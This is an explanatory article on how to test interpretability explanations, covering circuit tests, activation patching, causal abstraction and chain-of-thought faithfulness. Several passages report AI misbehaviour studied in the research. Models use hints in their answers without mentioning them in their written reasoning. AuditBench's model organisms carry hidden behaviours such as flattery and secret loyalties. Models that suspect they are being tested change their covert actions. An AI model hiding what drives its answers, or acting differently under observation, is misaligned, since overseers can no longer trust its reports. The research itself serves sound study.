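However, compiled networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero and no two features share a direction. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore train a more ordinary network to imitate the compiled one. During training, they run the network on one input but replace the activation of one part with its value from another input. They train its output to change as the program's output would under the same swap.

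With this training alone, parts outside the intended circuit also affected the output. A stricter version swaps activations in those parts too and penalises any change in output. Training continued until the networks passed both checks on every validation example. When the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead of swapping them, parts outside the circuit did affect the output, so the known circuit is reliable only for some kinds of intervention.

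The benchmark has 86 small networks, and Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding methods on 16 of them. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which nodes to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, a faster approximation based on gradients, did poorly, but a version that uses Integrated Gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. The strict training may have biased this comparison, because it left the networks with very small gradients.

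Researchers can also use known circuits to see which errors a method makes most often. On the same 16 networks, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three methods missed connections more often than they included irrelevant ones, with missed connections making up 72–81% of their errors. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of 163 components in 84 such circuits, so researchers can also test whether an AI agent correctly explains what each component does.

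### When the planted answer misleads

If a network solves its task without the planted signal, every method will have low recall, even a good one. Researchers can detect this by removing or shuffling the signal and checking whether accuracy stays the same. Such failures are common. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trained networks to follow 30 compiled programs and had to exclude 21 because they didn't reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs. A finer check is to vary how often the signal is planted. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), a coloured block marks the class in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%, and attribution to the real content should fall as the network relies more on the block.

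The network may also use only part of the planted pattern. A common benchmark for graph networks plants a "house", a square with a triangle on top, but *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) shows that the square or the triangle alone leads to the right prediction nearly as often. If the network uses only the square, an explanation that names only the square is correct, yet it would have reduced recall, along with perfect precision, when scored against the whole house. Testing the network on smaller pieces of the pattern shows whether it needs the whole pattern.

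The opposite mistake is to leave out something the network needs. Suppose one input is the signal plus the lighting, another is the lighting alone, and the network subtracts the second from the first. The lighting is unrelated to the label, so a benchmark would count it as a false positive even though the network uses it. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) calls such inputs suppressor variables and notes that many benchmarks avoid such realistic correlations. If precision drops only when the background correlates with the signal, the analyst should alter the background and check whether the output changes before blaming the method.

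Planted mechanisms are often simpler than learned ones, and a sign of this is that every method does well. All the methods, including the linear GWAS, found all the additive height variants, so these variants couldn't show which methods were better. The artificial variants were also independent of their neighbours, whereas real variants that lie close together are often inherited together. The remedy is to add harder cases, such as interactions and correlated inputs, until the methods' scores differ.

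Results from even a realistic test may not apply to the network of interest. This is a particular concern with model organisms, which are language models that researchers train to have a hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 of them, with behaviours such as flattery or secret political loyalties. An AI investigator found the behaviours more easily in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations. It did best with tools that only query the model, although tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped.

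Training a behaviour into a network can leave traces that make the behaviour too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 model organisms with the models they were made from. Differences in activations on unrelated text were enough to reveal what the researchers had trained in, and the researchers considered these traces artificially strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers trained in the same behaviours by different methods. In most cases, the hardest version to interpret was much harder than the easiest, and interpretability tools succeeded less often than earlier work had suggested.

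A score that depends this much on the training method is weak evidence about behaviours that arise naturally. Testing several training methods shows the dependence, and mixing unrelated data into the training should weaken the artificial traces. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also recommends checking that the altered model keeps its general abilities and that its text and activations still resemble the original model's. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it remains unclear whether success on implanted behaviours transfers to natural ones.

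Analysts can make the test more relevant by keeping it close to their own case. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real network, analysts train one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check whether the planned method finds it. If the method fails on a network with the same architecture, data and settings as the real one, that is a good reason to choose another. Even if it succeeds, its explanation of the real network still needs to be tested.

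## Intervene on the internal parts an explanation names

Some explanations name parts inside the network, such as a neuron, a sparse autoencoder feature or a circuit. An analyst can test such an explanation by changing the named part's activation while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This requires full access to the network but no planted answer, and it tests the network the explanation describes.

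### What a probe leaves open

Take a small network that scores film reviews. Its input $x$ is 3 for a positive review and 1 for a negative one. The hidden nodes are $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = x$ and $h_3 = 4$, and the output is

$$s = 2h_1 + h_3$$

A probe trained on either $h_1$ or $h_2$ separates positive from negative reviews perfectly. But the output doesn't depend on $h_2$, so removing it wouldn't change the network's scores.

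Trained networks also carry information that they don't use. A language model's embeddings contain a lot of information about each word, and much of it passes through the later layers whether or not they use it. A 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues, cited in Méloux and colleagues' dead salmon paper, showed that probes can detect such inherited information even when the model doesn't use it. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either, because the network may store it in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

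### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation overwrites a part's activation with a fixed value, usually zero or the part's average over many inputs. Activation patching overwrites it with the activation from a different input:

1. Choose two inputs that differ only in the property of interest, such as "a wonderful film" and "an awful film", and that lead to different outputs.
2. Run the network on both and save the activations.
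3. Run it on the first input again, but replace the named part's activation with the one saved from the second input.
4. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record the output.
5. Divide the change in output by the difference between the two original outputs. A result of 1 means that patching this part reproduces the whole difference, and 0 means that it has no effect.
6. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, and with other parts of the same size for comparison.

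In the example, the output is 10 for the positive review and 6 for the negative one. The table shows the output for the positive review after each intervention. Averages are over equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

| Node | Accuracy of a probe | Set to zero | Set to its average | Patched from the negative review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 100% | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| $h_2$ | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
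| $h_3$ | 50% | 6 | 10 | 10 |

Patching $h_1$ reproduces the whole difference between the reviews, and no intervention on $h_2$ has any effect. Patching $h_3$ changes nothing, because it has the same value for every review, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 4. An analyst who used only zero ablation might therefore wrongly include $h_3$ in an explanation of how the network detects sentiment, although it has no information about whether a review is positive. In normal operation $h_3$ is also never zero, so in a larger network the later layers might respond unpredictably to a zero value.

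Patching finds only the parts whose activity differs between the two inputs. If both reviews are in English, it won't find the parts that recognise English, even if the network needs them.

The direction of the patch can matter too. Suppose the output is the larger of two nodes, and both are 3 for a positive review and 1 for a negative one. Patching one node's value from the negative review into the positive one leaves the output at 3, because the other node is still 3. Patching in the other direction raises the output from 1 to 3. The analyst should patch both ways before concluding that a node has no effect.

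### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Researchers usually judge a circuit by three criteria from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues' study of the language model GPT-2 small. Let $F(M)$ be the average strength of the behaviour in the whole model $M$, and $F(C)$ its average strength when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the parts in $K$.

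- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, so the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. This is narrower than faithfulness in the general sense, because it concerns only the output.
- Completeness: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of parts in the circuit. Damaging the circuit and damaging the whole model in the same way should have the same effect.
- Minimality: for every part $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ of other parts such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ makes a large difference. The circuit should contain no idle parts.

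Faithfulness alone isn't enough, as an example with a backup pathway shows. Suppose a network has a main node $m = x$ and a backup node $b = \max(0, x - m)$, and outputs $m + b$. For $x = 3$, the main node is 3 and the backup is 0. Setting $m$ to zero raises $b$ to 3, so the output is still 3.

| Parts set to zero | Whole network | Circuit with $m$ only | Circuit with $m$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
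| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $m$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| $m$ and $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with only $m$ is faithful but not complete, since the network still works without $m$ and the circuit doesn't. Adding $b$ makes it complete. The larger circuit is also minimal, because removing $b$ changes its behavior once $m$ is gone.

Wang and colleagues found such backups in GPT-2 small when they studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Their circuit has 26 attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The whole model scored the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one, and the circuit scored it 3.10 higher, or 87% of the whole model's gap. When they removed all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the gap shrank by only about 5%, because other heads took over.

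In 2023, McGrath and colleagues called this phenomenon the "hydra effect". Ablating a component that seems important may not change the behaviour, because redundant pathways make up for the loss. An unchanged output after a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a part has no role. Researchers can ablate the part together with its likely backups, or hold the later parts at their original activations during the ablation so they can't compensate. In the example, holding $b$ at 0 while removing $m$ lowers the output from 3 to 0.

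Checking completeness takes a lot of computation. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers test only a sample and may miss a subset that would have revealed a backup component.

### Test a proposed algorithm by swapping values

A circuit shows where a computation happens. An explanation may also specify which algorithm the network follows, but two algorithms can give the same outputs for every ordinary input. For example, a network that adds three numbers, $a + b + c$, might compute $a + b$ and then add $c$, or compute $b + c$ and then add $a$.

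Causal abstraction is a framework for distinguishing such cases. The analyst maps each intermediate value in the algorithm to a part of the network, then makes the same swap in the algorithm and the network. If the algorithm describes the network well, their outputs should still match.

In a network that adds $a$, $b$ and $c$, an analyst can test whether a hidden node holds $a + b$ or $b + c$ by running the network on the input (1, 2, 3) but replacing that node's activation with the one from (4, 5, 0). If the node holds $a + b$, its new value is 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds $b + c$, which is 5 for both inputs, the output should stay at 6. An output of 12 supports the algorithm that computes $a + b$ first and rules out the one that computes $b + c$ first.

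The standard score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. How strongly a high score supports the algorithm depends on the choice of inputs. For example, if the two inputs differ only in the second number, both algorithms predict the same result, so the swap can't distinguish between them.

A network can spread a value across several nodes. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, learns directions in the activations that behave like the algorithm's intermediate value when swapped. The method allows more explanations to be tested, but it also adds ways for a wrong explanation to pass the test.

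### Patches that open an unused route

In 2023 Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. In a small example network, the hidden nodes are $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Normally only $h_3$ affects the output, because $h_1$ does not enter it and $h_2$ is always 0.

Suppose an analyst claims that the network stores $x$ in the sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$. To test this, the analyst runs the network on $x = 1$ and changes the sum to 3, its value for $x = 3$, while keeping the difference $h_1 - h_2$ at 1. This makes $h_1$ equal to 2 and $h_2$ equal to 1. The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as the network gives for $x = 3$. The false explanation passes the test, although neither node normally contributes to the output.

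Patching each node separately reveals the mistake, because replacing $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone has no effect and replacing $h_3$ alone changes the output to 3. The patch also gave $h_2$ a value it never has on real inputs, which is another warning sign.

Wu and colleagues, who had used distributed alignment search, replied in 2024. They argued, among other things, that the method's explanations still allow people to predict and control the model, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). That is a reasonable defence if the goal is control. But a successful patch is not enough to show how the network normally works, because the patch may have created the pathway it appears to reveal.

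### Scores that depend on the ablation

The results for $h_3$ in the film review network depended on how the analyst ablated it, and the same happens with real circuits. Zhang and Nanda (2024) compared ways of patching language models, such as replacing words in the second input or adding random noise to the embeddings, and found that the choice of method can change which parts look important. As with the InterpBench networks, a circuit can pass a test in which researchers swap activations but fail one in which they set them to zero.

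A circuit's faithfulness score applies only to the type of ablation, output measure and inputs used to compute it. Reporting the score for a second type of ablation shows whether the conclusion depends on which type is used. If the two scores disagree, the circuit may still support a narrower claim, such as which parts carry the difference between two names.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Several incompatible explanations can pass even when the method is fixed. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three nodes each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to examine every possible circuit.

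Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer on every validation example when everything else was removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations that treated every node as a logic gate consistent with its activations. A search in the opposite direction started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping values gave the predicted outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, at 159 locations in total.

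XOR has several natural descriptions, including "at least one input is 1, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These need different intermediate values, so a network could not compute both at the same nodes. Both descriptions passed the value-swapping test here, although the test was meant to show which one is right.

The count of 85 probably overstates the problem. The search required only that a circuit reproduce the behaviour, so it also accepted circuits that included unused parts or left out backup parts. Requiring circuits to be minimal and complete would remove some of these. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the smallest circuits still leaves more than one explanation, and they see no good reason to reject a different explanation because it uses one more node.

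The networks were also tiny, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect larger ones to behave differently. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two nodes to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. The number of explanations did fall as a network was trained on more logic gates at once, up to about four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

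An analyst who only wants to predict or control a behaviour can use any circuit that does so reliably, but one who claims that the model uses one particular algorithm needs to look for alternatives. A practical start is to repeat the search with different settings. Parts that appear in every successful circuit deserve more confidence than parts that appear in only one.

### Alignment maps that do the computing

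A more basic problem is that researchers can choose how to map activations to the algorithm's values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can align any network with any algorithm if it is flexible enough.

One assumption is that different inputs always lead to different activations. A flexible map can then recover the whole input from the activations and compute the algorithm's intermediate value itself. After a swap, it can convert the new value back into activations that lead to the predicted output, if such activations exist. The test succeeds because the map does the computing, and the network may not implement the algorithm at all.

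Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. When the task was to complete sentences with the right name, their maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a simpler task, deciding whether two pairs both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones, flexible maps reached over 80% on random networks. Earlier researchers using simpler maps had found the first layer easier to align with the algorithm than later layers, but this pattern disappeared with more flexible maps.

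One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which read a value from fixed directions in the activations. The proof doesn't apply to these, and most published work already uses them. However, there is good evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, so a linear map can miss a correct explanation. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

In their experiments, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy as language models trained for longer. An analyst can therefore report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, on inputs not used to fit them, and test the same maps on a copy of the network with random weights. If a simple map works on the trained network but not on the random copy, the result is much harder to attribute to the map.

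### Statistical tests and a shared benchmark

Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the circuit criteria into statistical tests. One checks whether the circuit and the whole model are equally likely to do better on a given input. Another compares the circuit with random circuits of the same size, since retaining 87% of a behaviour is not impressive if random circuits retain 85%. The minimality test compares the effect of removing each connection with the effect of removing one known to be irrelevant.

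The tests were applied to six published circuits. Circuits built into a network by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. The tests can reject a circuit that scores well because of its size, but several incompatible circuits could still pass them all.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the same tasks and models. It tests circuits that keep progressively larger shares of the model's connections, then combines the faithfulness scores across these sizes into two measures. The first measures how well the circuits perform, and the second measures how closely they match the whole model's behaviour. A circuit can outperform the model if it leaves out parts that hurt performance. For example, a circuit with 120% of the model's performance gets a high score on the first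 measure but is penalised on the second.

Methods that estimate the effect of patching from gradients and methods that learn which connections to keep were the best at finding circuits. Another part of the benchmark tests how well methods find where the model stores a particular variable. Distributed alignment search performed best on this part, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual dimensions of the activations.

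Participants in a shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop later in 2025 improved on these results. Combining several methods helped with circuits, and one team made gains on variables by using non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues warn about this kind of flexibility, because a better score on the variable part of the benchmark may reflect a more capable map rather than a better account of the model.

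### Do important features change the output?

Interventions can also check attribution scores for internal features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* for the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer of GPT-2 small. They trained a probe to predict from the feature activations whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the prediction.

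They then selected 116 features that the probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. They steered each feature by raising it slightly while GPT-2 processed a sentence, and recorded the change in the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and these effects for a linear probe, both ignoring their signs ("importance") and keeping them ("direction").

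| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The correlation of 0.26 is statistically significant but weak, so a high SHAP score is a poor guide to which feature will change the output. SHAP's correlation with direction was not significant.

The result for direction is weaker evidence about SHAP than it seems. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activation and its average in a set of background sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these signed scores over 2,000 sentences from the same dataset as the background, so positive and negative scores mostly cancel, and the sign of the average depends largely on which sentences were in the background. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.50 over the 2,000 sentences. Its average score is −0.04 if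 its background average is 0.52, and +0.04 if its background average is 0.48. The weight itself doesn't depend on the background sentences, which probably explains its correlation of 0.41.

SHAP scores for individual sentences avoid the cancellation. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared these scores with the effects of ablating features. Among active features, the correlation with the direction of the effect was still only 0.14, so SHAP was a weak guide to direction even in this fairer test.

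SHAP explained the probe, but the interventions acted on GPT-2, which may not use the information the probe found. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately, because people usually want to know which features affect the language model. Their results are evidence against using a probe's SHAP scores to identify those features, but they don't show that SHAP is unfaithful to the probe.

Agreement between the methods did not mean that they predicted the effects of steering. For a second probe, a small neural network, the rank correlations between SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, but none had a correlation above 0.28 with the steering effects. When the researchers tested random sets of 20 features instead of all 116, no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

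They also edited 100 pairs of sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, this fell to 52%, barely better than chance. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, so something relevant may have been lost even when the scores are low.

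### Does a single neuron have one job?

The dispute over whether neurons have one main meaning depends partly on which of these tests people use. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main meaning. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with a different meaning on each side can still count as clean. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and notes that the percentage depends on how many weak activations people include and what they count as a single meaning. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda objects that Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely.

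A list of texts that activate a neuron is the same kind of evidence as a successful probe. It shows what the neuron responds to, but not what it does for the model. In November 2026 Cammarata and others at Goodfire published a companion paper with interventions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run of a newer Qwen model, and its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This supports their focus on strong activations, but an average over ordinary text could still hide serious damage to a rare behaviour.

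Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents describe neurons and tested the descriptions. Given a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a neuron that responds to one common word would also pass. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. This test is closer to the circuit criteria, because the predicted values have to work in the rest of the network. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

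In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Although these inputs look unrelated, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

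Part of this consistency comes from the architecture. A neuron of this kind always adds the same list of numbers to the model's running total, scaled by its activation, so its direct contribution can vary only in size and sign. Later layers may use that contribution differently in different contexts. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* states the opposing view, that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, depending on the context. Patching the neuron between contexts and following the effect through later layers would test that view more directly than reading the neuron's output alone.

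Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. A correct label for each neuron therefore isn't enough to explain the behaviour. Nanda makes a similar point in Hindustan Times with a hypothetical example, in which a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a dangerous plan only when a neuron for socks is also active. Ablating either neuron in other contexts wouldn't reveal this, so when a behaviour involves several neurons, its explanation has to be tested on all of them together.

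## Test what a language model writes about its own reasoning

A language model's written reasons are output from the same network that gives the answer, whereas an attribution score or a circuit comes from a procedure that someone applies to the network. The written reasons therefore might not describe how the model reached its answer. But the model processes a chain of thought before it answers, so that text can help cause the answer.

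*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. A text has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decides, and causal faithfulness if the model's prediction also depends on the text. An answer can't depend on reasons the model writes afterward, so those reasons can only have explanatory faithfulness.

### Insert a hint

In a hint test, the analyst gives the model a reason to change its answer and checks whether the written reasoning mentions it. The first four steps below follow Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, and the last is a control:

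1. Ask the model multiple-choice questions and record its answers.
2. For each question, pick at random an option that the model did not choose, and add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Ask again, and keep only the questions where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning for those questions mentions the hint.
5. Repeat with a neutral sentence instead of the hint, and count how many answers switch to the same options anyway.

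Suppose the results for 1,000 questions are as follows.

| Answer after the hint | Reasoning mentions the hint | Reasoning does not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to the hinted option | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Stays the same | 90 | 630 | 720 |
| Switches to another option | 10 | 70 | 80 |

When the model switched its answer to the hinted option, its written reasoning left out the hint in 140 of 200 cases, or 70%. The reasoning left out the hint in 840 cases overall (84%), but these can't all be counted as unfaithful. In 630 of them the answer stayed the same, so there is no sign that the model used the hint, and a faithful text would not have needed to mention it.

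Some of these 200 answers would have switched without the hint, because any small change in wording can affect an answer. If 40 answers switch to the same options after the neutral sentence, the hint caused only about 160 of the switches. If all 40 accidental switches are among the 140 silent cases, the model used the hint silently in 100 of 160 cases, or 63%. If none of them are, it did so in 140 of 160, or 88%.

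Early hint tests found low rates of disclosure. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 biased prompts, such as ones where the correct answer to every example question was (A). Accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

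Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test on three small models with 3 to 8 billion weights. In every combination of model, dataset and hint, at least 80% of the switched answers came with text that didn't mention the hint. This rose to nearly all of them when the hint was hidden in metadata or in black squares that marked the option. Another language model judged whether each text mentioned the hint. It agreed with the researchers' labels only 80% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

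The rate also depends on what counts as a mention. In *Lie to Me* (2026), judges decide whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning uses it as evidence or defers to it. Reasoning that brings up the hint only to question it or check it independently does not count. This rule excludes token mentions, but it also excludes reasoning that openly reports the hint and then gives other reasons for the same answer. The judges see only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning, so they can miss later mentions.

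### Edit or truncate the reasoning

A hint test checks whether the model left one particular reason out of its explanation. To find out whether the answer depends on the reasons the model did write, the analyst can edit that text and have the model answer again. Lanham and colleagues introduced four such edits in 2023. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as follows.

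| Edit | What the analyst does | Expected if the answer depends on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the text off before it reaches the answer | The answer changes |
| Adding a mistake | Puts an error into one step and lets the model write the rest | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the text with meaningless symbols, such as dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part and lets the model write the rest | The answer stays the same |

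Sun and colleagues measure the change in the probability of the original answer. If that probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when the text is cut short, the score is 0.3. This measure detects smaller effects than counting changed answers does.

Lanham and colleagues found that models' answers depended on the chain of thought much more on some tasks than on others. The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on easy science questions. On most tasks, larger models depended on it less than smaller ones did.

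An unchanged answer shows that the model didn't need the text, but the text may still describe its reasoning accurately. For example, a model that can add two numbers without writing anything down might write the same steps it carries out internally. A model may also correct an inserted mistake, which looks like unfaithfulness in this test even though the model used the text.

Another test changes the network instead of the text. Tutek and colleagues (2025) train the model to forget the content of one reasoning step, then check whether it still gives the same answer without a chain of thought. They count a text as faithful if forgetting at least one of its steps changes the answer, which favours long texts. If each step had an independent 10% chance of changing the answer, a text with five steps would pass 41% of the time and one with ten steps 65%. Sun and colleagues instead use the share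 of steps that change the answer when forgotten, which removes this advantage.

Researchers can also edit specific statements in the reasoning. In a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models often wrote that they suspected they were being tested. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed these statements and fewer when they added such statements, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. This is good evidence that the statements affected behaviour, although the models may have had other reasons they did not write down.

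### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text must leave out much of a computation spread across a whole network, so failing to mention the hint doesn't prove that the stated reasons are false.

The researchers applied two other tests to the texts that failed the hint test. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. In the forgetting test, at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B texts that could be tested counted as faithful for every dataset and hint. Another model, Gemma, had higher rates when dots replaced the reasoning and lower rates in the forgetting test.

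They also sampled 128 answers per question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ texts mentions the hint. If $n$ samples switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of them mention the hint, this probability is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

It reached nearly 0.9 with 16 texts for Gemma and the professor's hint. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and more samples made little difference for the metadata and black squares. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign of incompleteness and attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits.

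That conclusion is too strong. They generated more texts, not longer ones, and the probability that at least one of $k$ texts mentions the hint rises with $k$ if the model ever mentions it. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its texts would reach about 0.9 with 16 texts. Someone who reads a single text would still find no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava also used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the hint's effect passes through the written text. One way to check this is to remove the hint from the question but keep the reasoning the model wrote when the hint was present. If the model still gives the hinted answer, the text carried some of the hint's influence. They found that the text can carry this influence without mentioning the hint.

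The text in these cases affects the answer, but it can still mislead. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write three arguments for option B, and those arguments lead it to answer B. A reader couldn't tell from the text that the model would have argued for another option without the professor's opinion. The text is a faithful explanation if the claim is only that these arguments led to the answer, but not if the claim is that it shows why the model chose B over the other options. As with input scores, the analyst has to state the claim before choosing a test.

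### Predict the model's behaviour on new inputs

A good explanation should help a reader predict how the model will respond to similar inputs. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and writes that it did so because the applicant missed three payments. A reader would predict that the application would have a better chance without the missed payments, and an analyst can test this by removing them and running the model again.

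The prediction test needs a baseline in which readers predict the model's answers without seeing the explanation. If they predict 70 of 100 new answers correctly without it and 78 with it, the explanation adds 8 percentage points. If a model is right 90% of the time, anyone who knows the right answers can predict 90% of its answers without an explanation, so the most informative cases are those where the model makes mistakes.

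Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, noticed this problem in familiar tabular datasets, where a high score may reflect knowledge of the task rather than of the network. Their test uses three networks that play an open-world game with different goals, such as finding diamonds or avoiding attacks on monsters. In the test, a language model explains another network's decisions, but the same procedure would work for self-explanations.

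For each explanation, an evaluating model wrote five predictions of the form "if this part of the game changes, the network will do that". The researchers made each change, ran the network and counted the correct predictions. Explanations from a language model without a structured workflow scored 0.99 for fluency but only 0.14 for faithfulness. Faithfulness rose to 0.18 when the model was asked to reflect on its draft, and to 0.46 when it had to test uncertain claims by running the network and drop those that failed.

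Kim and colleagues point out that the score measures whether an explanation's predictions hold, not how much of the network's behaviour the explanation covers. An explanation with a few safe claims can score well, so they also report how informative each explanation is.

### Do the measures agree?

If all these measures captured the same property, improving a model on one should improve it on the others. Sun and colleagues tested this with a framework called FaithMATE. They sampled several chains of thought per question, scored them with one measure, and trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. Then they checked whether the model had also improved on the other measures.

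They used three models with 4 to 8 billion weights and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Besides the four edits and the forgetting test, they included CC-SHAP, which compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the reasoning.

| Measure used for training | Measure checked afterwards | Cases with an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four edits | Forgetting test | 40 of 48 (83%) |
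| Forgetting test | Four edits and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 (85%) |
| One of the four edits | Another of the four edits | 96 of 144 (67%) |

The two measures do share something, since only about half the cases would improve by chance if they were unrelated. Sun and colleagues conclude that the forgetting test is the more reliable training target. The counts hardly support this, since 83% and 85% are nearly the same, and the second figure leaves out one training set-up for one model. Their better argument is that the gains varied more in size when they trained on the edits. Even the most effective training on edits raised the forgetting score by only about 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

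The paraphrasing score was the least likely to improve along with the others. When the researchers trained models to react to inserted mistakes, it got worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model does well on the paraphrasing test by keeping its answer and on the other three by changing it, so a model that becomes more sensitive to any change in the text will do better on those three and worse on paraphrasing. For example, combining the Llama models trained on early answering and filler tokens raised the early-answering score from 0.12 to 0.38 but moved the paraphrasing score further from the ideal of 0, from −0.022 to −0.040.

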